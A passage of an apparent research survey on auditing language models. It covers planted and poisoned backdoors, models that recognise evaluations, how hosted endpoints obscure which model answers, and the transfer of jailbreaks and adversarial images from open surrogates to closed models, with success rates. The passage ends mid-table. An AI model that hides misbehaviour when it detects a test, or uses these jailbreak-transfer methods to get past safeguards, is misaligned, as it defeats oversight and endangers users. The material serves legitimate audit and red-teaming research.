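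Sheshadri and colleagues class these prompting tools as black-box, but an ordinary chat page doesn't let a visitor write the model's side of the conversation or remove the chat format altogether. Anyone running downloaded weights can do both, so the results don't show that a public endpoint is enough. The weights may matter more for the control they give over the input than for reading activations. The agent was also a fairly weak model by current standards, and it often failed to use good evidence. In one case the autoencoder showed features about programming contests in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

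The value of a tool also depends on the behaviour it is used to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 versions of a Llama model, each with a planted bias about patients' race, sex or age in its medical answers. All three of their tools that used the model's internals helped find the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. Queries alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning.

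Their larger point is that planted behaviours are uncertain stand-ins for real ones. Training a behaviour into a model can damage its general abilities, which affects what the tools find. In one set of 19 models with planted behaviours, a simple tool that reads a model's internals found more of the planted behaviour in the models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may instead be easier to find than real ones, because narrow training leaves traces that a gradually acquired behaviour might not. Success rates from these games are better for comparing tools than for predicting how often an audit of a real model would succeed.

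### Training data instead of weights

In some cases the best evidence is in the training data. Lamerton and Roger trained models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. They did so in about 70% of such conversations and almost never in others.

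They then tried five query-based methods, including direct questions and prefilled replies. None detected the loyalty in any model when the auditor didn't know who the politician was, even if the auditor knew which circumstances triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most methods succeeded far less often. Testing every combination of person and circumstance would take 50,000 conversations, assuming 50 of each and 20 conversations per combination. Some of the hits would also be false positives. With full information, an automated auditor got loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations with the smallest model before any loyalty training.

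The behaviour was easier to detect from the training data. Lamerton and Roger asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random training conversations for how worrying they looked. When one-eighth of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the top rating, and five of those were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, three got the top rating, and one of those was poisoned, which is enough to start an investigation. However, outside testers rarely have the data, even when they have the weights. Lamerton and Roger didn't try internal methods, so their result doesn't show whether access to the weights would have worked as well.

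### Searching the weights for triggers

Access to the weights clearly helps in finding ordinary backdoors with a fixed trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, without running the models. The method failed against backdoors designed to defeat it.

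Even a partial result can be useful. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* never triggered the DEPLOYMENT backdoor, but it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, so a human tester would know where to look next.

False alarms are a bigger problem when backdoors are rare. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read the raw weights of other networks and answer questions about anything unusual in them. The model had seen no backdoors in training, but it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on a standard type of backdoor. At one setting it caught 94% of backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 20% of clean ones. If 10 networks in 1,000 had backdoors, it would flag about 9 of them along with 198 clean ones, so fewer than one in twenty flagged networks would have a backdoor. The networks had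 only about 2,000 parameters each, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a full-sized model.

Probes can detect when a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that were built without using the trigger and detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. This makes probes promising for monitoring a deployed model. They are less useful for an audit before release, because they have nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger.

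### What cryptography can hide

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor with a secret key, and anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing a few of its details.

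Their result about queries is that any classifier has a backdoored version that no efficient tester can tell from the original by querying it. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoor works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce.

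Access to the weights helps only partly against this backdoor. An inspector with the weights might notice the part of the classifier that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't find any input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, for a much narrower class of models. Here the tester D has the complete weights and the training data, and for every efficient D

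| P(D flags a backdoored model) − P(D flags a clean model) | ≈ 0

where the difference shrinks faster than one over any power of the problem's size. They proved this for random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of a small network consists of random numbers and only the last layer learns. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer depends on a different hardness assumption. In both cases the dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers.

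Neither of the stronger constructions applies to large language models, whose weights all change during long training, and Goldwasser and colleagues call them a proof of concept. The constructions still rule out any general guarantee that access to the weights will reveal every backdoor. The remedies Goldwasser and colleagues discuss include proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure with genuinely random numbers, which is outside-the-box information.

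*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) narrows the threat. Many real backdoors come from poisoned training examples, and the paper considers those in which the secret rule enters only through the examples' labels. If the attacker's training run can learn the rule from m labelled examples, a defender with m examples can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. But the defender needs examples that include triggered inputs, which the weights don't supply, so the proof offers little help if nobody has yet seen the backdoor in action.

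### When the model notices the test

Developers now check for test recognition more directly than for any other hidden behaviour, and some of the checks require only querying the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) shows the model records of both real use and tests, and asks whether each came from an evaluation. If the model can't tell them apart, its behaviour in the tests is better evidence of how it will behave in real use. Some recognition may be unavoidable, since many tests involve high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to a model in real life.

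A model can also detect that it is being tested without mentioning it, and a tester who sees only the text will miss this. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on measuring and suppressing this unspoken recognition. Anthropic has also trained autoencoders that describe a model's activations in words. According to jeibros, in *claude knows when youre testing it*, these descriptions pointed to unspoken test recognition in under 1% of real conversations and in 16% to 26% of safety evaluations. The signal fell when researchers rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. Any single description could be wrong, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. This is probably the clearest practical gain from internal access so far, and it had to come from the developer.

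Testers can use steering to check whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects the results. They suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test, repeat the test and compare the results. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview findings, reports that the steered model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

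The model may refuse harmful requests partly because it treats them as tests, but steering may also have weakened something it needs in order to refuse. In the summary's darknet marketplace case, the description of the activations mentioned both a safety evaluation and an increasingly manipulative user. A model should detect manipulation whether or not it is in a test, and steering that suppresses both would make it more compliant for reasons unrelated to tests. A rise in misbehaviour under steering is therefore a good reason to distrust the original score, but it doesn't show how the model will behave in real use.

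## What a public or demonstration endpoint hides

A tester who steers a model's activations knows which model it is. At an endpoint, the tester often can't be sure which model wrote a reply, what instructions the model had, or whether a refusal came from the model or a filter. These details affect what a test result means, and some of them change from day to day.

### The path of a query

A hosted service may answer a tester's request with a different model from the one the tester selected. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, it used classifiers to detect suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, these checks initially applied at the account level, and users could regain the newer model by verifying their identity. Two testers who sent the same prompt could therefore get answers from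 different models because of what each had asked before. The request logs named the model that answered but didn't show how close an account had come to the threshold for rerouting.

The service then adds the operator's system prompt, which may change the result and which the tester usually can't read. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that the new model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products reports that the company largely fixed this by updating the system prompt of its chat site, claude.ai. A tester using the programming interface, where customers write their own system prompts, would probably still have found the problem.

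Next, an input classifier checks the request. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier blocks something, the company's programming interface returns a label that marks the reply as a classifier's refusal and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A tester learns much more from this than from a bare refusal, but still doesn't learn which part of the request caused the block, how close the request came to passing, or what the model would have answered.

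The service may also send the request to another model. Anthropic's API customers can ask for blocked requests to be retried on a fallback model, while Anthropic's apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. Each API reply includes the name of the model that wrote it, but the tester has to check every one. After a switch, the API sends later messages in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. If a ten-message attack on Fable 5 triggers a classifier on the third message, the last seven could therefore go to Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who scored only the final reply would then mistake Opus 4.8's result for Fable 5's.

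The operator also decides how the model draws its tokens. It may have changed the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, or excluded unlikely ones. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an error in August 2025 that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a few people who asked questions in English got Thai characters in the answer. A tester who sees one strange reply can't tell whether it came from the model, the settings, a fault or chance.

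An output classifier may then stop the answer partway. If the tester has asked for fallback and for the whole reply at once, Anthropic's interface discards the partial answer, so the block appears to have come before the model wrote anything. Only the token counts show that the model had begun to answer, which matters to a red team because the model may have been complying.

Finally, the service logs the exchange, but the tester can't see whether anyone reads the log or uses it to improve the filters. If a jailbreak works on Monday and fails on Tuesday, the operator may have blocked it, or Monday's success may have been luck, as many successes were in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues.

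### A safeguard that users could not see

Labels are useful only if the operator applies them to every intervention. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card for Fable 5, which described safeguards that would, without telling users, make the model less useful for developing frontier language models. Anthropic planned to alter the prompt, steer the activations or apply a small amount of extra fine-tuning rather than switch to a different model, so a tester who checked the model's name would have seen nothing unusual.

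Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But a team measuring how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research would quite likely have been affected. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports critics' concern that academic researchers would no longer be able to benchmark the model. A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

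### Which layer stopped the attack

Even when every layer works as described, a single success rate can't show which of them is doing the work. In an invented service, 5% of attacks pass the input filter, the model complies with 60% of those, and 10% of the resulting answers pass the output filter. The overall success rate is

0.05 × 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 0.3%

Two services can each have 0.3% of attacks succeed, one because its filters block the rest and the other because its model refuses them without any filters. A tester who counts successes gives both services the same score, but if attackers find a way past the first service's filters, its model will comply with more attacks than the second's.

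| What fails | Service with filters | Service without filters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Output filter | 3% | 0.3% |
| Input filter | 6% | 0.3% |
| Both filters | 60% | 0.3% |

The last two rows assume that the steps are independent. In particular, they assume that the model would comply as often with the attacks that the input filter blocks as with those it lets through. This is doubtful, because a disguise that gets a request past the filter may also help to persuade the model, or may confuse it. If the model would comply with a share c of the blocked attacks, its success rate without filters is

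0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95c = 0.03 + 0.95c

This could be anything from 3% to 98%. With c at 10%, it would be 12.5%.

Labels like Anthropic's solve part of this problem. For 1,000 attacks on the first service, they would show that the filters blocked 950 at the input and 27 during the answer, the model refused 20, and 3 succeeded. Without labels, the tester would see only 3 successes and 997 failures. But the labels don't reveal c, since the model never answered the 950 requests blocked at the input. To measure c, the tester needs an agreement with the developer to switch the filters off.

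Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have the same weights. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners with the relevant safeguards lifted, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect the cyber tasks and send them to Opus 4.8 (Anthropic). An outsider who tested Fable 5 through its endpoint could easily have concluded that the underlying model was no better at cyberattacks than Opus 4.8.

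### One name, several behaviours

A model with the same name and version number can behave differently depending on which servers run it. In August 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine load-balancing change it affected 16% in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

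Products built on a model can also change while the model stays the same. For six weeks in spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained about its quality. The company traced this to three changes in the product, which affected different users at different times. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that neither the programming interface nor the weights had changed. Similar changes could alter how often a model refuses.

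Resellers are even less reliable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to closed models, and found that 187 research papers had used them. They tested 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares replies to chosen prompts with those of known models. A failure suggests that the seller has substituted another model but doesn't prove it. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and 37% through the resellers. Some harmfulness scores were lower than the official model's and others were higher, in some cases nearly double. A red team using such a service could report a jailbreak that fails on the official model, or miss one that works.

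### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

The site LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, shows visitors replies from two anonymous models, asks which is better and ranks the models by the votes. When Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was not the version it released for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

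LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version's replies were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd (Tsai, *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*). Yann LeCun later said, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the company had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit" (The Decoder).

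Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release, and that the site let some companies withhold scores they didn't like. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody customises anything. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

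The Llama 4 votes measured preference, not safety, but a company could make the same substitution in a safety test by offering the variant that refuses most. A demonstration page may also run a configuration that no product uses, as when a company invites people to attack a new classifier. Testers of a closed model can't check for such differences by downloading the released weights and comparing their behavior, as anyone could with Llama 4.

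### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

Statistical tests can detect some substitutions. In the method of Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, the tester sends the same prompts to an endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The tester then calculates

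D = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If one model wrote both sets, D should be close to zero. To see how large a D could arise by chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the sets many times and recalculates D each time.

With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it typically detected a change in about three-quarters of trials. The changes included watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's released weights. A tester can also check for drift by comparing an endpoint's current replies with its earlier ones, even if the model is closed.

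Later researchers were less successful with this test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its power to detect providers using quantised versions of smaller models was usually close to 5%, about the same as the false-alarm rate at the standard threshold. The test could also flag honest providers, because different serving software could change the same model's output. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced an alternative that ranks each reply from the endpoint among replies from a trusted copy of the model. If the models match, every rank should be equally likely.

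A provider can make detection harder by answering only some requests with a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by running each reply through the claimed model and scoring how surprising it is:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the negative log-probability of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are its mean and variance under the claimed model. When an honest provider uses unusual settings, all the scores tend to shift together, so the test first adjusts the temperature to cancel that shift. It then counts the replies that still score above 3, because a substitute model is more likely to produce them.

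The researchers tried this with 200 requests, about a tenth of which went to a substitute model. The test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it wrongly flagged endpoints that made no substitution no more than 6.9% of the time. In the settings where the researchers compared all three methods, adapted versions of the two earlier tests never detected the substitution. But the new test also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was an older model from the same family. It also requires the weights of the claimed model, so nobody outside the developer can use it to check a closed one.

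### Query limits and bans

Rare failures take many queries to find. By the 3/n rule, a tester needs about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000. At 10,000 queries a day, that takes 30 days, and the chance after the first week is about 50%. Meanwhile, the operator may change the system, so the first and last queries may not test the same version. Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits may prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. They also argue for continued access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that other testers can repeat the work.

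Anthropic also counts blocked requests against its rate limits and charges for some of them, including those in biology, even if the model wrote nothing. The company does this to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but it also makes honest testing more expensive.

Bans make the statistics harder to interpret. A forum post, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes OpenAI's warning that it might temporarily revoke access to the model if suspicious activity passed certain thresholds. OpenAI's current documentation still describes such thresholds for cybersecurity traffic. If a tester's first 500 attacks cause the service to restrict the account, the next 9,500 are weak evidence of what a new user could do, so the tester can't apply the 3/n rule to all 10,000.

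Spreading the queries over several accounts might avoid this but could break the terms of use. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, notes that researchers can attack public systems without special access. It also says they risk claims for breach of contract or for circumventing terms of service, which is one reason testers ask developers for legal protection.

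### When the provider recognises the tester

A provider that recognises a tester could also change its answers on purpose. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite a Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. Japanese regulators used it to look for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, which made the problem look smaller than it was.

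Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a provider would need to change. In their example, an auditor sends 400 queries to a classifier, 200 for each of two groups of people, to check whether it approves both groups at similar rates. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by half a percentage point. If the gap is one percentage point over the limit, the provider can pass by changing

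0.01 × 200 = 2 answers

If the auditor knows the true answers to 20 of the queries, perhaps from using the public service as an ordinary customer, the chance of catching a changed answer is 1 − (1 − 2/400)²⁰, or about 10%.

One proposed remedy is for the provider to answer a much larger set of queries in advance. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method, private information retrieval, to look up some of the answers without revealing which. The provider has to falsify many more answers to hide the same gap, which makes the falsification easier to detect. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor instead compares the answers with what prior knowledge suggests they should be. Both methods suit a fixed set of questions better than red-teaming, where the attacker often uses each reply to write the next prompt.

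Access to a model's internals can help expose false answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and built a dataset in which half of the reported answers belonged to a different input. A detector given only the classifier's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.5, however many queries it had. The AUROC rose by 0.08 on average when the detector was also given the classifier's raw score, and by about another 0.11 with the hidden layers. This brought it to about 0.7, a level at which a detector still makes many mistakes. The classifiers took only five numbers as input, so the figures may be very different for language models.

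None of these studies found an AI developer deliberately deceiving a red team, but ordinary safeguards can mislead one unintentionally. If a service sends accounts that behave like attackers to a weaker model, red-teamers will test the weaker model while other customers use the stronger one.

### What only the endpoint can show

Developers can reasonably reply to many of these complaints that users and attackers meet the endpoint, with its filters, system prompt and bans, so testing it shows how the deployed system behaves. Someone with only the weights of Mythos 5 could measure its skill at cyberattacks, but not how hard it is to get past Fable 5's classifiers or how the claude.ai system prompt affects conversations about suicide. Even a ban can be a useful result, because a service that stops a tester after 500 attacks may also stop a real attacker.

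This is right, but only for the service as it is now. An endpoint test provides little evidence of what would happen if the filters failed, someone stole the weights, or the operator changed the system. Anthropic evidently wanted both kinds of evidence, since it ran some evaluations on Mythos 5 without the safeguards and others on Fable 5 with them, and stated which it used each time.

### What to record

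For other people to interpret a result from an endpoint, the tester should record:

- the product and the seller, such as a chat page, a demonstration, the developer's own programming interface or a reseller
- the type of account, whether the tester had verified their identity, and any warnings, restrictions or bans
- the model requested and, for every reply, the model that the service named as having answered
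- the date and time of every query
- the tester's own system prompt, the sampling settings, the tools available and whether automatic fallback was on
- the complete response, including refusal labels and token counts as well as the text
- every attempt, including errors and blocked requests, so that readers can see what a success rate is a share of
- replies to a fixed set of harmless prompts, sent several times each at the start, middle and end of the work, so that a statistical test can check whether the system changed in between

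## Using an open model to test a closed one

Testers who can't get a closed model's weights, and who risk a ban if they send it thousands of attacks, can develop attacks on an open-weight model instead. They can work on this stand-in, called a surrogate, for as long as they like. Then they send only the finished attacks to the closed model, and any attack that works on both models has transferred.

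Searching for attacks on an open surrogate can save many queries to the closed target. A GCG search may try hundreds of thousands of suffixes, but the tester only has to send the best one to the target. The surrogate also supplies gradients and log-probabilities, which the target's endpoint may not. But the two models have different weights, so an attack that works on the surrogate may not work on the target.

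### Why attacks transfer

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why attacks transfer between models in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that networks with similar training data and objectives give similar outputs for the same inputs, even if they represent those inputs very differently inside. An attack written as text should then transfer, because both models take the same text as input, while an attack on one model's activations should not.

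They prove this for a simple case. Suppose that one network computes

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a list of H activations and w combines them into an output. A second network has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input, and any input that fools one fools the other. But adding a vector δ to the activations changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging vector for the first network, the second change is on average only about √(2/(πH)) times the size of the first. With 4,096 activations, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the change goes in the wrong direction.

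Their results mostly fit this. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Altered pixels fooled the other classifiers nearly as often as the one under attack, but altered activations seldom fooled the others. For language models, they optimised "soft prompts", vectors fed straight into the model in place of words, which almost never worked on another model. Text suffixes transferred between models that accept both text and images, though success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. The researchers never varied the training data, so these results are better evidence of which attacks transfer than of whether shared data is the cause.

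Jailbreaks may also transfer because models have similar internal features. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open-weight models. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model's activations, and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. Among the most similar pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on one model consistently tended to work on the other. Jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so similarity helps but isn't necessary.

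The researchers then fine-tuned some surrogates on their targets' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, to make them more like the targets. In all three pairs tested, the models became more similar and jailbreaks transferred better, although the training data included none of the target's answers to harmful requests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't isolate internal similarity as the cause. Training on a target's answers may change the surrogate in other ways, and similarity levelled off early in training while transfer followed a different curve. All the targets were open models, so it is uncertain how well this would work on a closed one.

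Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for a more specific feature. They made 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four small models and measured how far each suffix moved the activations away from the direction linked to refusal:

push = a · v − a′ · v

Here v is the refusal direction, a is the activation vector for the request alone, and a′ is the activation vector for the request with the suffix added. Suffixes with a larger push transferred better. Similarity in meaning between two requests hardly helped predict whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. Much of this analysis concerned transfer between requests on a single model. Across models, suffixes from the more resistant Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen2.5 than suffixes from Qwen2.5 did on Llama 3.2.

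### From suffixes to invented conversations

Zou and colleagues made surrogate attacks on chatbots famous in 2023, when they optimised GCG suffixes on open models and used them against closed ones. According to Gupta and colleagues, suffixes optimised on Vicuna raised a score for helpful but harmful answers by around 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. This figure covers all four models together, so it doesn't show how much they differed. Ehghaghi and colleagues, who measured success differently, later put the transfer of GCG suffixes between open models at about 15%.

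Attacks in ordinary language now transfer very well to some closed models. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the surrogate. Its program writes an imaginary conversation, including the target's replies, that ends with a harmful request. It sends this as one query, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 5. The program then uses the scores to write better conversations, with up to 100 attempts for each of 50 harmful goals. The search uses only the surrogate's replies and no gradients, so the advantage of an open model here was unlimited querying.

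The researchers took 40 conversations that scored 5 on the surrogate and sent them unchanged to five closed models. A score of 4 means the answer gave nearly complete instructions, and a 5 means it gave a detailed guide that a novice could follow.

| Target | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
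| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% |

The two Claude models differed by only one attack out of 40, which is too small a difference to mean anything. The gap between the Claude models and the others is much too large to be chance. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute it to Anthropic's safety training, but they tested through public interfaces, where filters could have had the same effect. The choice of surrogate might also matter, since gpt-oss-120b comes from OpenAI and its weaknesses may resemble those of other OpenAI models. However, this wouldn't explain why the attacks worked as well on Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5.

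The scores need some caution because gpt-oss-120b was both the surrogate and the judge. The researchers selected the attacks it rated highest, so any attack that exploited a quirk in its scoring could also have received an inflated score on the new targets. They left checks by people or other judge models to future work.

### Images that closed models misread

Surrogates also work against multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. In two 2026 studies, researchers made small changes to a picture, at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, so that a model would describe a different scene of their choosing. These attacks are not jailbreaks, because the model doesn't have to break any rule to misread an image and answer an ordinary question incorrectly.

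Both teams developed their attacks on image encoders (networks that turn a picture into activations), such as the openly available CLIP. The target model described both the altered picture and the intended scene, and the teams counted an attack as successful if a judge model scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. Their success rates can't be compared with the jailbreak rates, which use a different scale and threshold.

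*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests one attack on six closed models. The attack succeeded on 92.5% of images with GPT-4o but 60.8% with GPT-5.4. Newer models weren't always harder to fool, as the rate rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

The range was even wider in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where a single method succeeded on 49.2% to 95.5% of images, depending on which of 24 models it was used against. The average for the paper's ten "frontier commercial" models was 77.1%, but several of those, including Kimi K2.5, have open weights. The rates for GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3 ranged from 77.2% to 85.7%.

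These figures are a poor basis for ranking the two methods, because the two teams got different results even for the same attack. Both tested the older MPCAttack on Gemini 3.1 with the same threshold, and one measured 62.5% while the other measured 77.6%.

A safeguard can still fail if a model misreads an image. Nie and colleagues asked models to check pictures for violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content. Altering the pictures reduced the share of unsafe ones that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%.

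Unlike these attacks, image jailbreaks failed to transfer between models in two earlier studies cited by Gupta and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues explain that an image acts on the language part of a multimodal model much like an edit to its activations, which transfers badly. A misreading attack is probably easier to transfer because it needs to match features that many image encoders share, while a jailbreak image must also overcome a particular language model's refusals. Nie and colleagues did find that later layers of CLIP represent pictures similarly to two open multimodal models, but they couldn't check this for closed models because they had no access to those models' activations.

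### Whether open models resemble closed ones

Some surrogate testers test only an open model and assume that a closed one has the same weaknesses. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check this assumption. They ran the same 16 black-box attacks, with the same 100 harmful requests, on six models behind commercial interfaces and five small open ones.

| Share of requests | Commercial interfaces | Small open models |
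|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer without any attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Newly harmful after an attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| No longer harmful after an attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answer after an attack (total) | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The total is the first row plus the second minus the third. Attacks succeeded more often on the open models (36.8% compared with 26.5%), but the attacks turned safe answers into harmful ones on almost the same share of requests. The open models' higher total therefore comes from requests they would have answered without an attack.

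Attacks also stopped the open models from giving some of the harmful answers they gave when asked plainly. Many attacks disguise a request as code, scrambled text or pictures made of characters, which a small model may not understand. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but, on average, to only 24.8% after an attack. A tester who uses a small surrogate could therefore discard an attack that would work on a more capable target.

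An attack can only turn an answer harmful if it was safe to begin with, and the open models started with fewer safe answers. Of the requests that each group first handled safely, about 23% (20.4/89.7) turned harmful for the closed models and 33% (21.2/64.0) for the open models, so the similar overall rates of 20.4% and 21.2% don't mean that the two groups are equally robust.

The group of models behind commercial interfaces also includes DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. Without it, the group's total falls from 26.5% to 22.0%, and the share of newly harmful answers from 20.4% to 17.1%. Totals vary widely even among the closed models, from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 46.1% for Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash. Hong and colleagues warn that the groups differ in size, safety training and the services around the models, so access alone can't explain the differences.

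Open models were also a poor guide to which attack to try first. GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly rewrites jailbreak templates, was the most successful of the 16 attacks on all five open models, but on only one of the six closed models, GPT-5.2. CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task, was the most successful attack on Claude Sonnet 4, with a 68% success rate, and on GPT-4.1, with 94%.

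### What a failed transfer shows

If a transferred attack gets a harmful answer from the closed model, the tester has found a failure in that model, however different the surrogate is. If the attack fails, the tester learns almost nothing about whether other attacks would work, because this one may simply have depended on some peculiarity of the surrogate.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attacked each of four open models both directly and with conversations developed on the other three. The table shows how often the models' answers scored 4 or 5.

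| Source of the attacks | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
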